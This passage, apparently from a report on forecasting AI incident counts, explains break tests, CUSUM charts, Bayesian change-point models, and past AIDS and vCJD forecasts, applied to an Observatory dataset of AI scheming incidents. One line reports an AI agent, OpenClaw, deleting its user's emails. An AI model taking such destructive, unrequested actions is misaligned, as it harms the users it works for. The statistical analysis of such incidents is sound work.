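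The simplest correction for searching over five dates is to multiply the p-value by five, which gives 5 × 0.0032, or about 0.02. This is a little too strict, because neighbouring splits share most of their data. If 52 incidents fell at random over six months, at least one of the five dates would reach 9.6 no more than about 1.1% of the time, so the break is still statistically significant under either calculation.

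The corrected result is no longer significant if incidents are moderately clustered. If the variance of the counts is twice their mean, G falls by half, to 4.8. The p-value is then 0.03 for a date chosen in advance and 0.14 after multiplying by five. The corrected p-value stays below 0.05 only if the variance is less than about 1.45 times the mean, and the Observatory's daily counts varied around their trend 1.8 times as much as expected under a Poisson model.

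We can't tell from the six counts how much clustering to assume. Within each half, they vary less than Poisson counts usually would. But a three-month burst of attention raises neighbouring counts together, so the counts within each half stay similar and the burst looks the same as a step.

### The standard tests

The economist Gregory Chow proposed the usual test for a known date in 1960. It fits one regression to the whole series, then separate regressions before and after the date, and compares the errors. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, a set of lecture slides, uses this statistic:

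F = [(S₀ − S₁) / k] / [S₁ / (n − m)]

S₀ is the sum of squared errors from the single regression, and S₁ is the sum from the two separate regressions. There are n observations, k coefficients that may change at the break, and m total coefficients in the split model.

If the forecaster assumes a flat level on each side of month 3, S₀ is 87.3, S₁ is 6.7 and F is 48, with a p-value of 0.002. If the forecaster instead allows a sloping line on each side, F falls to 3.4 and the p-value rises to 0.23. S₀ drops to 25.1 because a single rising line explains most of the increase, while S₁ drops only to 5.7. The split model also has four coefficients for six observations, which leaves very little information for estimating the noise.

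When the date of a break is unknown, Richard Quandt suggested calculating the statistic at every permitted date and taking the largest. In 1993, Donald Andrews worked out how large that maximum has to be to indicate a break. The thresholds are much higher than for a known date and are hard to get right. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, corrected the published values for models with eight coefficients. With the usual settings, the uncorrected values had given false alarms 8.4% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

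Tests of American output after the Second World War show how searching for the break date can change the conclusion. Several economists believed that the growth trend had broken, perhaps with the oil shock of the early 1970s. Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, tested 158 quarters of data and found that F exceeded the textbook threshold of 3.1 at several dates. Simulated series with no break showed that the right threshold was 5.5 even for a mid-sample date chosen without a search, and 10.2 for the date with the largest F. The largest F in the real data was 6.14, which a search would match or exceed more than 40% of the time if there were no break.

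The same simulation method, known as the bootstrap, works for incident counts:

1. Fit a model with no break to the real series.
2. Generate a thousand or more artificial series from that model, with as much clustering as seems realistic.
3. Find the largest statistic in each artificial series.
4. Calculate the share of these that are at least as large as the real one. That share is the p-value.

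Boldea and Hall recommend always using the bootstrap, because it does better than the theoretical thresholds in samples of realistic size. In an example from Hansen with about 200 quarters of economic data and seven coefficients, the theoretical p-value was 0.008 and the bootstrap p-value was 0.106. A theory that assumes a large sample deserves even less trust when an incident series has only ten monthly counts.

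### Breaks near the end of the series

Tests for a break at an unknown date usually don't consider dates in the first or last 15% of the observations, a margin that Andrews recommended, according to the manual for *estat sbsingle*, a command in the statistics package Stata. A break that close to either end would leave too few observations on one side to estimate a separate model.

In the Observatory's paper, 15% of the 152 days is 23 days, so the latest break date the test allows is 18 February 2026. That excludes 23 February, when the OpenClaw agent deleted its user's emails. If that story changed how people report incidents, the standard test could not place the break on the right day.

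Hansen points out that these tests have low power near the end of the sample, which is the critical period for forecasting. Another test by Andrews compares the forecast errors in the latest few observations with those in earlier stretches of the same length. It needs a fairly long history, because with only six earlier months, the new month has a one-in-seven chance of having the largest error even if the trend hasn't changed.

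Even when a break is clearly significant, its date may be uncertain. Hansen estimated that the break in the economic series came in the last quarter of 1980. One standard method gave a 90% confidence interval from 1979 to 1982. Another, designed to be reliable for small breaks, gave an interval from 1981 to 2011, which excluded the estimated date.

### More than one break

A test for a single break can miss a pattern with two breaks. Suppose the monthly counts are 5, 5, 12, 12, 5, 5, as they might be if a story drew attention for two months. The best single split gives a G of 2.4, because every split leaves high and low months together on at least one side. A model with two breaks, up after month 2 and down after month 4, gives 8.3. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018), a survey of the field, singles out this pattern as hard for a single-break test to detect. The Observatory's counts,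 which rose, fell by about half and rose again, could cause the same problem.

 

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the standard method for several breaks at unknown dates. It first tests no break against one or more. If it finds any, it tests one break against two, then two against three, and stops at the first test that finds no further break. Each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm, so Boldea and Hall suggest a 1% significance level for each test when allowing up to five breaks. The procedure can also stop too early, so *Structural Breaks in Time Series* recommends starting with a test of no break against any number up to a maximum, which still works when a single-break test would fail.

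The method needs a minimum length for each segment between breaks. *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) writes the condition as

T(j+1) − T(j) ≥ εT

where T(j) is the date of break j, T is the number of observations and ε is the minimum share of the series in each segment. The usual ε of 0.15 allows five breaks. In a series of six months, it also allows a segment to consist of a single month, so a model with five breaks would fit every count perfectly and predict nothing. A sensible minimum for monthly incident counts is at least three or four months per segment, which rules out more than one break in the invented series.

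### Watching for a break as counts arrive

The tests so far look back over a finished series. Someone who monitors incidents every month needs a rule for raising an alarm, and repeating a 5% test each month would eventually produce a false one. The statistician E. S. Page introduced a better method in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart. It adds up how far the counts exceed a reference value and returns to zero whenever the sum would become negative:

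C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + count(t) − r)

For Poisson counts, the best reference value r for detecting a rise from a baseline mean μ₀ to a target mean μ₁ is

r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / (ln μ₁ − ln μ₀)

With a baseline of 5 and a target of 10, r is 5 / ln 2, or 7.2.

| Month | Count | Count minus 7.2 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −3.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | −2.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
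| 5 | 14 | 6.8 | 11.6 |
| 6 | 11 | 3.8 | 15.4 |

The forecaster raises an alarm when the CUSUM reaches a chosen level. A lower level catches a real rise sooner but gives more false alarms. The next table shows the average time to an alarm for Poisson counts, with the CUSUM starting at zero.

| Alarm level | Time between false alarms at a mean of 5 | Time to detect a rise to 10 | First alarm in the series |
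|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26 months | 1.7 months | Month 4 |
| 5 | 15 years | 2.6 months | Month 5 |
| 8 | More than 100 years | 3.7 months | Month 5 |

If the baseline is known, raising the alarm level from 2 to 5 makes false alarms about seven times rarer and adds one month of waiting. Here the baseline is estimated from 15 incidents in three months, and a 95% range for the true monthly mean runs from 2.8 to 8.2. If the true mean is 7, an alarm level of 5 produces a false alarm about once a year instead of once in 15 years. Clustering makes false alarms even more frequent.

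The baseline also has to rise with exposure. If use grows by 10% a month, an expected count of 5 passes 7 within four months, and the chart will soon raise an alarm just because use has grown. A forecaster who has a measure of exposure can scale the baseline, target and reference value by it each month. Late reports cause the opposite error, because an incomplete count keeps the sum too low.

### A step or steady growth

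Rejecting a constant level does not establish a break, because a series that grows smoothly also has more incidents in its second half. Choosing between a break and smooth growth matters little for next month's forecast but a lot for one six months ahead.

The next table shows three models fitted to the invented series. Deviance measures how far the counts lie from the fitted values. For a correct model with two coefficients, it should average about 4 here. A model with a constant level has a deviance of 10.4.

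| Model | Deviance | Forecast for month 7 | Month 9 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step after month 3 | 0.8 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Straight line | 2.6 | 15 | 19 | 25 |
| Exponential growth | 3.1 | 18 | 28 | 54 |

All three models fit acceptably. The exponential curve grows by 25% a month and predicts more than four times as many incidents in month 12 as the step model does. The step model has the lowest deviance, but it has an advantage because its date was chosen from the data. Adding a step after month 3 to the exponential model lowers the deviance by 2.3, which gives a p-value of 0.13 even before correcting for the search over dates. The estimated growth rate in that combined model is exactly zero, so the series shows no sign of growth within either half, but each half has only three months of data, which is too little to show much.

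The 95% range for the expected count in month 12 is 9 to 17 under the step model and 14 to 207 under exponential growth. The exponential range is wider because a small error in the monthly growth rate compounds over six months. Reporting only the range from the better-fitting model leaves out the larger uncertainty about which model is right.

A few more months of data would usually distinguish a step from exponential growth. If the fitted curves are correct, 95% of counts in month 9 should fall between 6 and 20 under the step and between 18 and 38 under exponential growth. Until then, the choice between them depends mostly on outside evidence, such as whether a new model reached all its users at once or spread gradually.

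If there was a step, the forecaster must also decide how much earlier data to keep. Hansen finds no good general theory for forecasting after a break and recommends using only the data after the estimated break date. Including some earlier months can reduce random error but add some bias, and Hansen sees little gain from complicated rules for choosing those months. In the invented series, following Hansen's recommendation leaves three counts to forecast from.

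### The Observatory's significance tests

Shaffer Shane and colleagues used two tests to compare daily incident counts in the first and last 32-day windows of their study. The Mann-Whitney test pairs each day in one window with each day in the other and counts the pairs in which the later day had more incidents, with ties counting as half. The count was 1,017 out of 1,024 (p = 5.2 × 10⁻¹²). Welch's t-test divides the difference between the two daily means, 7.9 incidents, by its standard error of about 0.77, which gives t = 10.29 (p = 8.7 × 10⁻¹³).

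Both tests treat the days as independent, which makes these p-values too small if neighbouring days resemble each other. With a correlation of 0.8, as in the earlier daily-count example, each window has about as much information as 3.6 independent days, the standard error triples and t falls to 3.4. With so few effective days, the p-value would be a few hundredths rather than one in a trillion. The 0.8 is an assumption, and at 0.5 the evidence would still be very strong. A difference this large is unlikely to be noise, but the exact p-values deserve little weight.

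The paper's regressions use all 152 days. A Poisson regression on the day number gives growth of about 47% a month, with a p-value of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴². Adding the daily volumes of scheming-related posts and of negative posts about AI lowers the growth rate to about 27% a month and raises the p-value to 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. When Shaffer Shane and colleagues refitted a model with a negative binomial distribution to allow for clustering, the p-value rose to 0.006. They describe the clustering as mild, and a variance 1.8 times the Poisson value would by itself have raised the second p-value only to about 4 × 10⁻⁶. The strength of the evidence depends heavily on how the model treats variation between days.

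None of these tests shows when a break occurred. The comparison of windows leaves out the 88 days between them, and a regression that assumes steady growth will find growth even if the rate only jumped once. The 314 incidents in the middle window narrow the possibilities slightly. If the rate jumped once from 2.0 to 10.0 a day, that total puts the jump about 17 days before the last window, around 23 January. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list no release in January. But slow growth followed by a burst in February would produce the same three totals, so the January date depends on assuming a single jump.

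The tests can't identify a cause either, because growth in use, misbehaviour or reporting could produce the same daily counts and the same p-values.

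## Estimating change points with Bayesian methods

A break test gives the probability of counts at least this uneven if the rate had not changed. Forecasters usually want to know how probable it is that the rate changed, when it changed, and what the next count will be. Bayesian methods answer these questions by treating the change point as an unknown with a probability distribution. The forecaster has to specify in advance how likely a change was and which rates were plausible, and in a six-month series those choices have a large effect on the answer.

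### One change in six months

In the simplest model, monthly counts follow a Poisson distribution, with one rate before the change and another after it. Each rate has a prior, a distribution that describes what the forecaster believed before seeing the data. This is usually a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b, written Gamma(a, b), which has a mean of a/b. For example, Gamma(1, 0.1) has a mean of 10 incidents a month and puts 95% of its probability between 0.3 and 37. The date of the change has a uniform prior, so in the invented series 4, 6, 5, 12, 14, 11, each of the five possible dates starts with a probability of one fifth.

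Comparing dates requires the marginal likelihood of each segment, which is the probability of its counts averaged over all the rates in the prior. For a segment of n months with S incidents in total, the Poisson likelihood is proportional to λ^S e^(−nλ). Multiplying this by the gamma density and integrating over λ gives

marginal likelihood = [b^a / Γ(a)] × Γ(a + S) / (b + n)^(a + S)

The formula leaves out the factorials of the individual counts, which cancel in every comparison. Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole, with Γ(S + 1) = S!. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the formula becomes

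0.1 × S! / (n + 0.1)^(S + 1)

If nothing changed, there is one segment with 52 incidents in six months, and its marginal likelihood is 1.92 × 10²⁵. A change after month 3 gives two segments, with 15 and 37 incidents. Their marginal likelihoods are 1,798 and 2.93 × 10²³, which multiply to 5.27 × 10²⁶. The counts are therefore 27 times as probable with a change after month 3 as with no change, a ratio called the Bayes factor.

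| Change after month | Estimated rate before | Estimated rate after | Bayes factor against no change | Probability of this date, if there was a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 9.6 | 2.1 | 6% |
| 2 | 5.2 | 10.5 | 3.4 | 9% |
| 3 | 5.2 | 12.3 | 27.4 | 76% |
| 4 | 6.8 | 12.4 | 2.6 | 7% |
| 5 | 8.2 | 10.9 | 0.4 | 1% |

The Bayes factor for a change at an unknown date is the average of the five Bayes factors for individual dates, which is 7.2. Averaging corrects for the search over dates. A forecaster who had named month 3 in advance would not need this correction and could use that month's Bayes factor of 27.

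The probability of a change also depends on how likely one seemed beforehand:

odds after the data = odds before the data × Bayes factor

A forecaster who gave a change a probability of 50% starts with odds of 1 and ends with odds of 7.2, or a probability of 88%. One who gave it 10% starts with odds of 1/9 and ends with odds of 0.8, or 44%. Because they started with different probabilities, they disagree about whether a change is more likely than not, even if they agree on every step of the calculation.

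The date is also less certain than the 76% may suggest. *A Bayesian framework for change-point detection with uncertainty quantification* (Berlind, Cappello and Madrid Padilla, 2025) summarises this uncertainty with a credible set, the smallest group of dates whose probabilities reach a chosen total. Here, the 95% set contains months 3, 2, 4 and 1 (most probable first), which are four of the five possible dates.

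### Changing the assumptions

The next table repeats the calculation with other priors for the rates, and with negative binomial counts instead of Poisson counts. The negative binomial rows keep the Gamma(1, 0.1) prior and need numerical integration because the formula above does not apply to them.

| Assumptions | Bayes factor for a change | Share of month 3 | Probability of a change from a prior of 1/2 | From a prior of 1/10 |
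|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, Gamma(1, 0.1), mean 10 | 7.2 | 76% | 88% | 44% |
| Poisson, Gamma(4, 0.4), mean 10 but narrower | 8.6 | 74% | 90% | 49% |
| Poisson, Gamma(1, 0.01), mean 100 | 1.6 | 77% | 61% | 15% |
| Poisson, Gamma(1, 0.001), mean 1,000 | 0.17 | 78% | 15% | 2% |
| Negative binomial, k = 10 | 1.7 | 49% | 62% | 16% |
| Negative binomial, k = 5 | 1.1 | 38% | 53% | 11% |

A very wide prior can bias the comparison against a change. The prior with a mean of 1,000 puts most of its weight on rates that would make a count of 12 almost impossible. A model with a change draws two rates from that prior instead of one, so it incurs this penalty twice, and the same counts become evidence against a change. The prior should cover the rates the forecaster finds believable for this database, and little more.

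Clustering weakens the evidence almost as much, and some clustering is likely in any incident series. With k = 10, the variance is twice the mean at a mean of 10, and the Bayes factor drops from 7.2 to 1.7. With k = 5, the counts give almost no evidence about whether the rate changed.

Changing the rate prior affects the estimated date of the change less than it affects the probability that a change occurred. Month 3 has a posterior probability between 74% and 78% across the priors. The date estimate is not robust to clustering, because a single high or low month is weaker evidence about where a segment ends when incidents cluster.

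### The coal-mining disasters

A standard test case for Bayesian change-point methods is the yearly number of British coal-mining disasters from 1851 to 1962. *Hierarchical Bayesian Analysis of Changepoint Problems* (Carlin, Gelfand and Smith, 1992) introduced a general way to fit change-point models by simulation, including models of Poisson counts. Lopes's lecture slides, *Gibbs sampler* (2014), apply this approach to the disasters with the same one-change model as above.

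The Gibbs sampler draws each unknown in turn while holding the others fixed. It draws the early rate from a gamma distribution based on the counts before the current change date, and the late rate from one based on the counts after it. It then draws a new date, favouring dates that fit those two rates, and repeats the cycle. After many rounds, the share of draws that land on each date approximates its probability. Lopes discards the first 10,000 rounds and keeps the next 10,000.

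The rate fell from 3.1 disasters a year to 0.9, most likely around 1890, with a 95% interval from 1886 to 1895. The one-change model has an exact solution, so Lopes can check the sampler against it, and the two agree to within a year. Simulation is necessary for models whose integral has no exact solution, such as those with clustered counts or several regression terms.

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) marks the 1887 introduction of the Coal Mines Regulations Act, a mine safety law, on its chart of the disasters. That year falls inside the interval, but so do eight or nine others, and the model contains no information about laws.

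### Several changes

*Estimation and comparison of multiple change-point models* (Chib, 1998) made it practical to fit several change points. The model gives each period a hidden state, which is the number of the current regime. In the next period, the state either stays the same, with probability p, or moves up by one, so it never returns to an earlier regime. This structure avoids a search over every combination of change dates, which quickly become too numerous to check.

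Koop and Potter (2004), in *Prior Elicitation in Multiple Change-Point Models*, point out that a constant probability p of staying in a regime makes the regime most likely to end in its first period, next most likely in its second, and so on. Fixing the number of changes causes a worse problem. The required change has to happen within the data, so all the prior probability of longer regimes goes to the last possible date. With Chib's settings for one change in the 112 years of disasters, that date gets 76% of the prior probability.

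That made little difference in the model with one change point, because the evidence for a fall around 1890 is overwhelming. In the model with two, the probability distribution for the date of the second change point had a large spike at the end of the series. The final regime then had almost no data, so the forecast depended heavily on the prior. Averaging over the two models, Koop and Potter got a probability of more than a third for two or more disasters in the following year, compared with about a fifth under uniform priors.

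The number of changes is uncertain even with 112 years of counts. In Koop and Potter's results, the data are about six trillion times as probable under a model with one change and a uniform prior as under a model with no change, but only 1.8 times as probable as under a model with two. *A Simple Bayesian Approach to Multiple Change-Points* (Lai and Xing, 2011) found three changes, around 1891, 1929 and 1947. A forecaster with ten months of incident counts should not expect to learn the number of changes from the data.

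### Updating the estimate each month

The methods described so far analyse a finished series. Adams and MacKay's method is designed for data that arrive one observation at a time. It keeps a probability for every possible run length, which is the time since the last change.

The method needs a hazard function, which gives the chance that a run of a certain age ends now:

H(τ) = P(a run lasts exactly τ periods) / P(a run lasts at least τ periods)

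If the hazard is constant at 0.1 a month, runs last ten months on average. For the coal-mining disasters, Adams and MacKay used weekly data and assumed an average run of 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years.

When a new count arrives, the update has five steps:

1. For each possible run length, calculate the probability of the new count from the prior and the earlier counts in that run. With a gamma prior and Poisson counts, this is a negative binomial probability.
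2. Multiply the current probability of each run length by that result, so that runs which predicted the count well gain weight.
3. Split each product. A share 1 − H carries on with the run one month longer, and a share H goes to a run length of zero, which means that the next month will open a new run.
4. Divide everything by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.
5. Add the new count to the total for each surviving run, and forecast the next month by averaging over the run lengths.

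The table applies this to the invented series, using a constant hazard of 0.1 and the Gamma(1, 0.1) prior. It shows the probabilities after each count, before accounting for a possible change at the end of the month.

| Month | Count | Current run began in month 1 | Current run began in month 4 | Mean forecast for next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 100% | | 5.1 |
| 2 | 6 | 94% | | 5.8 |
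| 3 | 5 | 91% | | 5.7 |
| 4 | 12 | 63% | 25% | 8.4 |
| 5 | 14 | 21% | 59% | 11.5 |
| 6 | 11 | 18% | 59% | 11.2 |

After the jump to 12, no change is still the most likely explanation, but the forecast has moved about halfway to the new level. A second high month makes a change more likely than no change. A CUSUM chart would raise its alarm in month 4 or 5, depending on the alarm level, but would not provide a forecast. The Bayesian forecast's gradual response is useful when the latest count is only a nowcast.

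### Recent methods for count data

Real incident series need a model that can handle clustering, growing use and more than one change. Cho, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *dsp*, describe a software package with a model for low, clustered counts whose level may jump. Its core is

log(expected count in period t) = log(exposure in period t) + μ(t)

where μ(t) is the logarithm of the incident rate, or of the reported rate if reporting isn't complete. The counts follow a negative binomial distribution, and the model estimates how much clustering there is. The user doesn't specify the number of changes. Instead, the prior pulls every change in μ(t) strongly towards zero, but has heavy tails so that a few large changes can survive. The strength of the pull also carries over from one period to the next, so the model can adapt to unstable stretches. An option applies the same prior to changes in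 slope, which gives a series of straight lines instead of steps.

Cho and colleagues demonstrate the count model on 140 four-week totals of campylobacter infections in northern Quebec. The estimated rate is fairly stable from 1990 to 1998 apart from a burst around 1997. The Observatory's five months of daily counts would give a similar number of observations, 152. A series of ten monthly counts would be far shorter, so the prior would determine much of the result.

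The package does not list change dates for count data because its change-point detector works only with continuous measurements. An example with American inflation shows how much the detector's output depends on the choice of summary. Two dates each had a probability above 80% of being change points when considered individually, but a stricter summary that considered all 838 monthly changes together found no clear change.

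Berlind and colleagues' method suits a forecaster who wants to date changes. It combines several single-change models, each fitted to what the others leave unexplained, and reports a credible set of dates for each change. In their simulations, these sets were about a tenth the size of those from competing methods and still contained the true dates as often as they should. The method also has a version for Poisson counts, but this does not by itself account for clustering.

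If the date of a change is known, as with the release of an AI model, only the type of change is left to determine. *Scalable model selection for count time series with structural breaks* (2026), a study of organ transplants in the United States and Italy, fixes the break at the start of 2020. It then selects between Poisson and negative binomial counts, and between models with and without a different slope after the break.

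### What this adds to a forecast

If a forecaster accepts the break after month 3 and treats the later average of 12.3 as the true rate, the 95% prediction interval for month 7 is 6 to 20. This interval ignores several uncertainties, which a Bayesian forecast can include one by one.

| What the forecast allows for | Month 7 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson variation around a known rate of 12.3 | 6 to 20 | 6 to 20 |
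| Uncertainty about the rate after month 3 | 5 to 21 | 5 to 21 |
| Uncertainty about the date, and whether there was a change | 4 to 20 | 4 to 20 |
| A 10% chance of a new change each month | 2 to 22 | 0 to 30 |

The third row gives a change a prior probability of one half. Averaging over dates moves the interval down slightly instead of widening it, because the other explanations all imply a current rate that is lower than 12 or close to it. Future changes matter most at longer horizons. By month 12, there have been six chances for a new change, with a 47% probability of at least one. After a change, the forecast can use only the prior for the new rate.

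Many models assume that no breaks will occur after the last one in the sample. In *Forecasting and Estimating Multiple Change-Point Models*, Koop and Potter (2004) observe that models with a small number of breaks do this implicitly. Their alternative allows new breaks during the forecast period, and the size of each can depend partly on earlier ones. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004) also allow for future breaks in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*. Their forecasts of US Treasury bill rates were better than those from methods that ignore breaks, especially at long horizons. An incident series lacks the decades of data that Treasury bills provide for estimating how often breaks occur.

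Suppose that in April 2026 a forecaster using the Observatory's data had assumed a 20% chance of a change each month and an exponential prior for new rates, with a mean of 138 incidents per 30 days, the average from October to March. The 95% interval for June would have been roughly 7 to 410, which contains the recorded count of 158. Steady doubling gave a range of 860 to 1,970 for the expected count. The change-point interval is too wide for much planning, but it would have shown how uncertain a June forecast based on five months of data was.

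### Steady growth, pulses and changes in reporting

The calculations above compare a sudden change with no change, but leave out steady growth. Steady growth can be modelled by having the expected count grow by a constant percentage each month. The prior for the level in the middle of the series is again Gamma(1, 0.1), and 95% of the prior for monthly growth lies between a fall of about a third and a rise of about a half. The Bayes factor for growth against a constant level is 8.6, slightly more than the 7.2 for a sudden change.

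If the three explanations start with equal probabilities, the data leave steady growth at 51%, a sudden change at 43% and a constant level at 6%. The earlier 88% probability of a change came from comparing a sudden change only with a constant level. Including growth also makes the forecast range for month 12 much wider, at about 1 to 120, because steady growth would bring the expected count to around 42 by then.

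A model can also combine a constant growth rate with a jump to a new level at one date. *Detecting interpolation errors in infant mortality counts* (2026) includes simulations of Poisson counts that follow this pattern, with 200 observations in each series. With only six observations, it would be hard to tell how much of an increase came from the jump and how much from the growth rate.

Classical tests have the same difficulty, as the next table shows. The pulse is the series 5, 5, 12, 12, 5, 5, and the test results come from the calculations in the previous section.

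| | Classical tests | Bayesian change-point model |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A p-value, and an estimated date with its own interval | Probabilities for a change and for each date, and a forecast |
| Choices required | Significance level, excluded margins, minimum segment length, noise model | Prior for the rates, prior for changes, noise model |
| Invented series, Poisson | p about 0.01 after searching five dates | Bayes factor 7.2 |
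| Same series, variance about twice the mean | p about 0.14 | Bayes factor 1.7 |
| Same series, allowing for growth | p rises from 0.002 to 0.23 for a break after month 3 | Growth slightly ahead of a sudden change |
| Pulse, one change allowed | Largest G is 2.4, not significant | Bayes factor 0.64 |
| Pulse, two changes allowed | G rises to 8.3 | Bayes factor 0.96 |

Neither approach detects the pulse when only one change is allowed. Allowing two changes raises the classical statistic, but also the threshold it must exceed. The Bayes factor stays close to 1 because most of the ten possible pairs of dates fit badly. Six months of counts are too few to distinguish a two-month pulse from chance. If the pulse is still under way, both approaches will treat it as a lasting step until the counts fall, although a model that includes future changes allows for that fall.

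Neither method can distinguish a shift in reporting from a change in the incident rate, although the Bayesian model can use outside information about the date. If the forecaster knew in advance that a new agent would reach all users at the end of month 3, and gave that date half of the prior probability of any change, the Bayes factor would double to about 15 and month 3's share would rise to 93%. But the calculation would be the same if the database had changed its scoring on that day.

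### Does the prior decide the answer?

One objection to Bayesian methods is that in a short series the result mostly reflects the prior. The invented series supports this objection, since the posterior probability of a change under Poisson counts ranges from 2% to 90% depending on the prior. Even a prior that looks uninformative can be strong. Lopes, for example, gives equal probability to every possible last month of the first regime, including the final month of the series, which would mean no change. With six months, this gives a change a prior probability of five sixths, and the posterior probability for the invented series would be 97%.

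Longer series reduce this problem. Lai and Xing simulated series of 1,000 observations with two changes and varied the assumed frequency of changes by a factor of 128. Their estimates were about equally accurate over most of that range. No incident series covers 1,000 months, and daily counts are a poor substitute because they are correlated.

Defenders of Bayesian methods reply that classical tests also involve choices, and that these are easier to overlook. The 5% threshold and the 15% margin at each end of the series are conventions. The minimum distance allowed between breaks can matter just as much. Lai and Xing simulated series of 2,500 observations with frequent changes and applied Bai and Perron's classical method with a minimum distance of 125. Its estimate of the number of changes was off by 1.6 on average, compared with 0.08 for Lai and Xing's own method. Lai and Xing acknowledge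 that a shorter distance would have reduced the errors in the classical method's estimated levels. They also generated the data from a model much like their own. In simulations with only four changes, Bai and Perron's method found the right number 90% of the time and Lai and Xing's 81%.

Frequentist and Bayesian change-point methods are also closer than the argument suggests. *Linking Frequentist and Bayesian Change-Point Methods* (Ardia, Dufays and Ordás Criado, 2023) proves that a common classical criterion for choosing the number and dates of changes is equivalent to the marginal likelihood of a particular Bayesian model, so anyone who uses that criterion has in effect adopted that model's priors.

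The reply shows that a classical test also needs assumptions, but this does not make the 88% any more reliable. With so few months of data, a forecaster should report the Bayes factor under two or three defensible priors and at least one clustered model, so that readers can combine it with their own view of how often such series change. If the results conflict, as they do here, the forecast should average over them. Scoring it later will show whether the intervals were wide enough.

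## How early forecasts of other new harms turned out

Several models can fit a short incident series about equally well but give very different forecasts. Similar past cases, called a reference class, offer further evidence about which forecasts to trust. The most useful are those where somebody forecast a new harm from its early counts and the outcome is now known. Epidemics and computer security provide some well-documented examples.

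### AIDS

In 1990, the epidemiologists Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir forecast the American AIDS epidemic from six yearly counts. New cases had risen from 920 in 1982 to 19,333 in 1987. The forecast relied on Farr's law, a rule dating from 1840 that epidemics rise and fall in a roughly symmetrical, bell-shaped curve. If x(t) is the number of new cases in year t, the rule amounts to

x(t+2) / x(t+1) = K × x(t+1) / x(t)

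so each year's growth ratio is a fixed multiple K of the one before. If K is below 1, growth slows every year and then turns into a decline that mirrors the rise. Nishiura (2007), in *Lessons from previous predictions of HIV/AIDS in the United States and Japan*, gives the forecast's K as 0.8647. Cases were due to grow by 13.7% in 1988, so the ratio for 1989 was 1.137 × 0.8647, or 0.983, and the decline would begin that year.

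| | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 1990 forecast, K = 0.8647 | 19,333 | 21,978 | 21,604 | 18,363 | 921 |
| Same start, K = 0.95 | 19,333 | 24,100 | 28,600 | 32,300 | 27,200 |

In the second row, raising K to 0.95 moves the peak from 1988 to 1992 and increases the total for 1988 to 1995 from about 92,000 cases to 247,000. Six yearly counts give only five growth ratios, and so only four estimates of K.

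Bregman and Langmuir projected an AIDS epidemic of about 200,000 cases. The national total passed that figure before a wider definition of AIDS took effect in 1993, and it passed 500,000 in 1995. Critics had objected as soon as the forecast appeared. According to Nishiura, their main evidence was a survey of blood tests from the late 1980s, which implied that the number of people with HIV was five times the total number of AIDS cases forecast.

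The forecast failed because AIDS develops years after infection. Nishiura cites an incubation curve from Japanese research in which only 6% of infected people develop AIDS within three years, and half within about eight and a half years. The case counts up to 1987 therefore contained almost no information about infections after 1984. Most of the people who would fall ill in the 1990s already had the virus by 1987.

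Back-calculation uses this delay. *Chronicle of an Epidemic Foretold*, a review of AIDS projections, gives its basic equation, which in slightly different notation is

A(t) = ∫ H(t − x) I(x) dx

Here A(t) is the number of new AIDS cases at time t, H(t − x) is the number of people infected x years earlier, and I(x) is the probability density of an incubation period of x years. Statisticians get A from case reports and I from patients with known infection dates, solve for H, and then use the equation to project future cases. Estimates of recent infections are the least reliable, for the same reason that nowcasts are least reliable for the latest month. If 6% of a group has fallen ill, each case represents about 16 infections, so a small error in the 6% changes the estimate a lot.

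According to *Chronicle of an Epidemic Foretold*, the first back-calculated projections from the US Centers for Disease Control were too high, and four successive sets came down towards the reported numbers. Back-calculation therefore did not remove the error, but forecasters could correct it with new data on infections and incubation, which the Farr's law forecast could not use.

Nishiura also examines Japanese projections, which were too high. About 19.6% of Japan's reported AIDS patients had already been reported as HIV-positive, so researchers multiplied reported HIV infections by 1/0.196, or 5.1, to estimate the true number. They also assumed that infections would grow linearly. But many doctors saw little need to report AIDS in a patient already on record with HIV, which would have made the 19.6% too low and the multiplier too high. In 1999 reporting these cases stopped being compulsory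 and they were no longer included in the AIDS total, so nobody could check the ratio or run a back-calculation on later data.

### Variant CJD

Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD) is a fatal brain disease that people caught mainly by eating beef from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. British investigators identified it in 1996. UK projections published between 1997 and 2003 ranged as high as tens of thousands of cases or more. *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* (Roberts, Riley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the UK has had 178 cases in all, that cases peaked in 2000, and that the most recent patient died in 2016.

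The early ranges were so wide because nobody knew the incubation period. Twenty early cases could be half of an epidemic of 40 if most patients fall ill within a few years, or 0.1% of an epidemic of 20,000 if most take decades. It is honest to give a range that covers both possibilities, but the public tends to remember the upper end as the forecast.

Later projections drew on far more data but were still too high. *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic* (Garske and Ghani, 2010) projected a later peak of about 11 cases a year, with a 95% interval from 1 to 65. Roberts and colleagues give the 2010 forecast for all future cases as a median of 390, with an interval from 84 to 3,000. The UK has had fewer than ten cases since then. The upper end of the forecast was based on the assumption that many people carried the infection without symptoms and could pass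 it on.

Evidence for those carriers came from stored appendixes. About one in 2,000 to 4,000 contained abnormal prion protein, which causes the disease. In a population of 60 million, that would mean 15,000 to 30,000 carriers. But researchers also found the protein in appendixes removed before BSE appeared and in people born after food controls began, so some of the positive results may have been unrelated to BSE.

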